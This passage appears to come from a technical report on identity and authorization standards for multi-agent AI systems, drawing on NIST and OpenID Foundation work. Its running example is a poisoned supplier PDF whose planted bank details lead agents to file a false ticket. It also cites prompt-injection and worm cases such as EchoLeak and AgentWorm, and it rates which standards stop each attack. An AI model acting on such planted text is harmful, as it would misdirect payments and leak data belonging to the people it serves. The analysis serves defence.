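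The first phase also leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, because organisations have more control over agents inside their own systems. An unknown agent that a client finds through its A2A card could be covered only in a later phase. It's less clear whether a known partner's agent, such as the freight company's, counts as untrusted.

The paper's questions to reviewers go beyond its scope. They cover which controls prevent direct and indirect prompt injection, and which limit the damage afterwards. They also cover how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the user may see the combined answer. The two salary averages that together revealed one person's pay are an example. Another question is how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do.

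### Which question each standard answers

The standards that matter most for chains of agents address different questions about a request. The last column gives the answers for the final step of the supplier example, when the ticketing agent contacts the ticket system.

| Standard | Question | Answer in the supplier example |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Which program is calling? | The ticketing agent |
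| OAuth scopes | What access does the token give? | Creating tickets |
| DPoP | Does the caller hold the key that belongs to the token? | Yes, it signed this request |
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | Who is acting for whom? | The ticketing agent, for the employee |
| Transaction tokens | What context follows the call? | The employee asked for a summary and follow-up tickets |

**SPIFFE** gives each running program its own identity. Its companion software, SPIRE, checks the program, issues it a short-lived certificate, and renews that certificate automatically, so developers have no permanent key to paste into a settings file. South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (OpenID Foundation, October 2025) points out that these checks depend on control of the computers involved. The purchasing company can check programs on its own servers, but the freight company can't see those servers. SPIFFE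 also doesn't describe how a program will behave. An agent infected by AgentWorm would normally keep its identity, because the worm edits a text file and doesn't change the program.

OAuth scopes are often too broad for agents, since a scope such as "create tickets" covers every ticket. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a token carry more detailed permissions, such as creating one ticket about one supplier.

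**DPoP**, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, ties a token to a private key. The token contains a fingerprint of the matching public key. For each request, the agent signs a short statement with the address, the type of request and the time. If *pk* is the public key and *H* the fingerprint function, the server accepts the request only if

$$H(pk) = \text{fingerprint in the token} \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Verify}(pk, \text{statement}) = \text{true}$$

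Someone who copies the token from a log can't sign the statement. A hijacked agent still can, because it holds the key.

Sources are unclear about whether DPoP is ready to use. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) lists it among extensions in development, while NIST describes it as a way to prevent many token thefts. South mentions it as one of two ways to meet an established security profile for banking. The most likely explanation is that DPoP is ready but its adaptation to MCP, which the OpenID Foundation separately describes as a draft, is not.

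**Token exchange** lets an agent trade the token it received for a new one that suits the next step. The agent presents the old token and its own credential to the company's login system, and names the system it wants to call and the access it needs. The new token can identify both the user and the agent, as delegation requires.

**Transaction tokens** are meant to carry the context of a request through a chain of internal services. A service near the start of the chain issues a short-lived, signed token that describes the original request, and later services pass it on. In March 2026, the OpenID Foundation wrote that the specification was still in development and not yet widely implemented.

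### The supplier request with exchanged tokens

In the original version of the supplier example, the agents used their own API keys and tokens, so their requests to the document store didn't identify the employee who had asked. Token exchange can fix this. In each token below, the subject is the person whose authority the agent uses, the actor is the agent using it, and the audience is the system that should accept the token.

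| Step | Subject | Actor | Audience | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee to orchestrator | Employee | None | Orchestrator | Read documents, create tickets |
| Orchestrator to retrieval agent | Employee | Orchestrator | Retrieval agent | Read documents |
| Retrieval agent to document store | Employee | Retrieval agent, previously orchestrator | Document store | Read documents |
| Orchestrator to ticketing agent | Employee | Orchestrator | Ticketing agent | Create tickets |
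| Ticketing agent to ticket system | Employee | Ticketing agent, previously orchestrator | Ticket system | Create tickets |

The main part of the last token might look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "purchasing-employee",
  "aud": "ticket-system",
  "scope": "tickets:create",
  "act": {
    "sub": "ticketing-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
  }
}
```

The outer "act" entry names the agent making the request, and the inner one names the agent before it. A careful login system would never let the scope grow along the way. If *S* is the set of permissions in a token and *R* the set that the requesting agent may ever use, the rule is

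$$S_{\text{new}} \subseteq S_{\text{old}} \cap R_{\text{agent}}$$

The retrieval agent therefore can't obtain a token for creating tickets, even if a hostile document causes its model to request one. South calls this progressive narrowing "scope attenuation."

The document store now receives the employee's identity and can filter the search by that employee's permissions. The ticket system's log shows that the ticketing agent filed the ticket for the employee at the orchestrator's request. If the retrieval agent's token leaks, the ticket system will reject it because the token has the wrong audience.

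Many current systems fall short of this. The OpenID Foundation reports that MCP connections don't pass the user's identity along, so the receiving system can't tell the user from the agent. South adds that MCP leaves open how a tool server should log in to the service behind it, such as Salesforce, and that developers often write their own solution.

### The same request with a poisoned document

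Suppose the outsider's PDF with false bank details is in the store again and misleads the agents as before. The permission filter lets the PDF through because the employee is allowed to read supplier documents. The orchestrator then requests a token from the login system to call the ticketing agent, just as it would for a genuine change.

The login system finds a valid token from the employee, a genuine orchestrator and a permitted scope, and issues the new token. The ticketing agent exchanges that token for its own and signs the request with the right DPoP key. The ticket system checks everything and accepts the ticket. A simplified version of its decision is

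$$\text{decision} = f(\text{subject},\ \text{actor},\ \text{audience},\ \text{scope},\ \text{expiry},\ \text{type of action})$$

The inputs to the decision don't include who wrote the PDF. They all have the same values as they would for a genuine ticket, so the decision is the same. Checking the tokens more often wouldn't change this.

Checking the earlier actors in the chain wouldn't help the ticket system either, because they are all the company's own agents and were all supposed to take part. The PDF doesn't appear as an actor because it never logged in or made a request. An investigator could use the log to trace the ticket back to the orchestrator, but would need a separate record of which passages the retrieval agent had returned.

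The tokens do limit what else the PDF could make the agents do, since they don't allow payments or contract deletions. A more detailed authorization might allow only tickets about delivery dates, so the ticket system would reject one about bank details. But someone would have to set those restrictions before any agent reads the PDF. If the orchestrator writes them afterwards, the PDF can influence them too.

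In this example, the employee asked for a ticket about anything that needed follow-up, and couldn't list the subjects without knowing what the documents contained. A stricter request would be safer but less useful, for much the same reason that CaMeL performs poorly on tasks it can't plan in advance.

A transaction token has a similar limit. It could show the ticket system that the employee wanted a summary and follow-up tickets for this supplier, but the false ticket fits that description. The token would be a good way to carry a note that the orchestrator had read an outside document, if developers added one, but other software would have to produce the note, for example by attaching information-flow labels.

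### Withdrawing authority from a chain

Token exchange requires a call to the login system at every step, which slows the chain down but lets the company refuse further tokens from one place. If an administrator blocks the orchestrator, it can't get new tokens, and any short-lived ones it already has will soon expire.

Agents' tokens often have long lifetimes. Members of the OpenID Foundation's group have seen companies store tokens that last four months, though the group recommends minutes for most tasks. A thief who steals such a token could have months to use it.

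Some token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let an agent narrow a token without contacting the login system. An orchestrator with a token for reading documents and creating tickets could restrict it to creating tickets, then pass the narrower token to the ticketing agent. The ticketing agent could add more restrictions but not remove any. South considers this suitable for loosely connected agents, but warns that nobody has a reliable way to withdraw all the tokens made from an original. If an administrator cancels the orchestrator's token, the ticketing agent may keep using its narrower copy.

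South suggests limiting the number of times a token can be used as well as its lifetime. If a hijacked agent can file one ticket per second and its token takes an hour to withdraw, it could file 3,600 false tickets. A three-use limit would reduce that to three. The ticket system would have to count uses across all copies of the token, because otherwise an agent could pass on ten copies and obtain thirty tickets.

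Short credential lifetimes also cause trouble for long tasks. South gives the example of an agent that spends weeks arranging equipment and accounts for a new employee. The agent needs an identity that outlasts anyone's login session, but such an identity is also worth more to a thief. If a step is unusual, the agent can use an existing OpenID standard, Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, to request approval on the responsible person's device and continue with other work while it waits.

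### Agents that serve several people

OAuth normally assumes that one person grants access to one program. But an agent in a team chat may post answers that everyone in the channel can read. South describes a finance director's agent in such a channel. If the agent uses the director's access rights, it may reveal salaries to colleagues who aren't allowed to see them, even if nobody attacks it.

The OpenID Foundation asks whose rights should apply when an agent works for a channel of twelve people. The safest rule would give the agent only the rights that all twelve share, but if one of them is a contractor, the agent could become nearly useless for the other eleven. Using everyone's combined rights would avoid this problem but expose most of what any member can read. The foundation says current frameworks can't express either rule. A company could build one into its own access software, but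 the software would have to check who can currently read the channel.

### Old failures or a new problem

*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST blog post by two of the concept paper's authors, argues that most of the trouble comes from familiar mistakes. People share their own passwords with agents. Developers give agents permanent API keys and leave them in readable files. Agents get more access than they need, or run on a laptop under the owner's account. Some systems ask for approval so often that users stop reading the requests. The post compares this to attacks in which criminals send login prompts to someone's phone until the person accepts one.

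NIST sees today's identity standards as the foundation to build on, though it accepts that agents create new problems and that standards will have to develop further. It warns that returning to old habits will bring back vulnerabilities that engineers have spent decades trying to remove.

Good evidence supports this view. The Drift thefts depended on tokens that worked for anyone who held them, and BodySnatcher depended on a shared secret and an email address. The OpenID Foundation calls credential sharing the most pressing threat to agent systems. Its members report that private equity firms let assistants log in with partners' credentials to research mergers, and that insurers' agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The logs then attribute the agents' actions to people. These observations don't come from a survey, so they don't show how common the practice is.

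Several readers objected in comments below the post. One wrote that even when every identity is known and every authorization is valid, there may be no way to tell whether an agent is still doing what the user intended. David Forbes of Block Vector Technologies argued that a system should check each consequential action against a recognised authority and refuse the action if it finds none. Another reader wrote, "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission." Some commenters sell competing approaches, but the supplier example suggests the gap they describe is real.

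An OAuth server checks the token on every request, so the objection is weaker where it assumes that systems check permission only at login. Booth and colleagues also ask whether policies could change when an agent gains new tools or data. More frequent checks would catch an employee whose access had ended or an agent that an administrator had blocked, but they would miss the false ticket because nothing they examine has changed.

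To reach a different decision, the ticket system would need more information, such as reliable provenance showing that the account number came from an outside document, or confirmation from the employee on whether they approve the change. The concept paper also raises the possibility that agents could state the intent behind their actions. That might help investigators, but it would be weak evidence that no prompt injection had occurred. The orchestrator would probably report that it was filing a follow-up ticket at the employee's request, and a model influenced by the PDF would have written that report.

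The OpenID Foundation's 2026 response says that tokens and access checks are not enough, and proposes adding a layer mainly for deciding which organisations, agents and tools to trust. Companies often keep lists of whom to trust by hand or rely on unsigned descriptions. The response recommends a system in which a few trusted bodies sign statements about others, so that software can check an unfamiliar agent automatically. It cites cable modems as a precedent. Manufacturers sign modem software, modems check the signature before running it, and operators can cancel keys across a whole network.

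The foundation's own standard, OpenID Federation, could provide this. It would help the purchasing assistant avoid a lookalike of the freight company's agent, a problem NIST has left for later. According to the response, the standard doesn't address prompt injection.

### Ten design tenets

NIST published the project's next main output, the post *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, on 27 October 2026 (Booth, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the concept paper had drawn more than 600 responses, which helped shape the post's ten tenets. The tenets cover consumer services as well as companies. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal, temporary access that is easy to withdraw. Systems should involve people when the stakes rise, keep logs that the agent can't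 alter, and separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try.

According to Biometric Update, NIST recommends combining delegation, minimal access, separate policies and access decisions by predictable software to guard against confused deputies. These controls would have protected the billing file in Hardy's story if the compiler had written the debugging output with only the customer's rights. They could also have stopped the ticket attack at ServiceNow. The administrator had asked an agent to categorise one ticket, so a token for that task could have let the agent change only that ticket's category. The Record Management agent then could not have copied the confidential text.

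The combination works less well against the supplier's PDF. The employee has delegated the task, the agents have little access, and predictable software decides according to a separate policy, but that policy allows the agents to create a ticket. A policy that required a person to confirm any new bank details would catch the false ticket, but someone would have to phone the supplier whenever the details really did change.

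NIST acknowledges that current standards and products don't yet satisfy all ten tenets, and intends to work on the gaps through demonstrations. The final product will be a practice guide with example systems. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, mentions a published summary of the comments and invites further feedback with no deadline. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI. The page still describes the demonstration as a potential project, so the guide probably won't be published soon.

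### Attack paths and standards

The table compares the standards with the attacks in earlier sections. "Covered" means a standard should stop the attack if every system involved uses it correctly. "Partly" means it limits the damage or supplies information that another control could use. The ratings are based on how the standards work, not on tests.

| Attack path | SPIFFE | OAuth scopes | DPoP | Token exchange | Transaction tokens |
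|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Status in 2026* | *In use* | *In use, version 2.1 in draft* | *Usable, MCP extension in draft* | *Published in 2020* | *In development* |
| Stolen token, as in the Drift breach | Partly | Partly | Covered | Partly | Not covered |
| Shared secret and email address, as in BodySnatcher | Partly | Partly | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Planted text that triggers an action, as in the supplier's PDF | Not covered | Partly | Not covered | Partly | Partly |
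| Planted text that leaks data through an answer, as in EchoLeak | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Search that returns a colleague's private file | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Partly | Partly |
| Permitted passages that add up to a secret | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Lookalike of another firm's agent | Not covered | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not covered |
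| Genuine outside agent that turns hostile | Not covered | Partly | Not covered | Partly | Not covered |
| Worm saved in an agent's settings, as in AgentWorm | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

DPoP prevents a thief from using a stolen token only if the thief doesn't also get the private key. Token exchange would block the BodySnatcher attack by requiring a valid token from the employee's own login, unless the platform still accepted an email address instead.

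If the purchasing assistant sends a lookalike agent a token meant for the freight company, DPoP prevents the impostor from using that token at the real agent. DPoP doesn't stop the assistant from contacting the impostor, which would still receive whatever the assistant wrote in its message.

Token exchange is rated "partly" for the colleague's private file because it only identifies the requester to the document store, which still has to apply a per-user filter with current permissions. None of the five standards would have stopped EchoLeak, because none controls which outside images a chat window may load.
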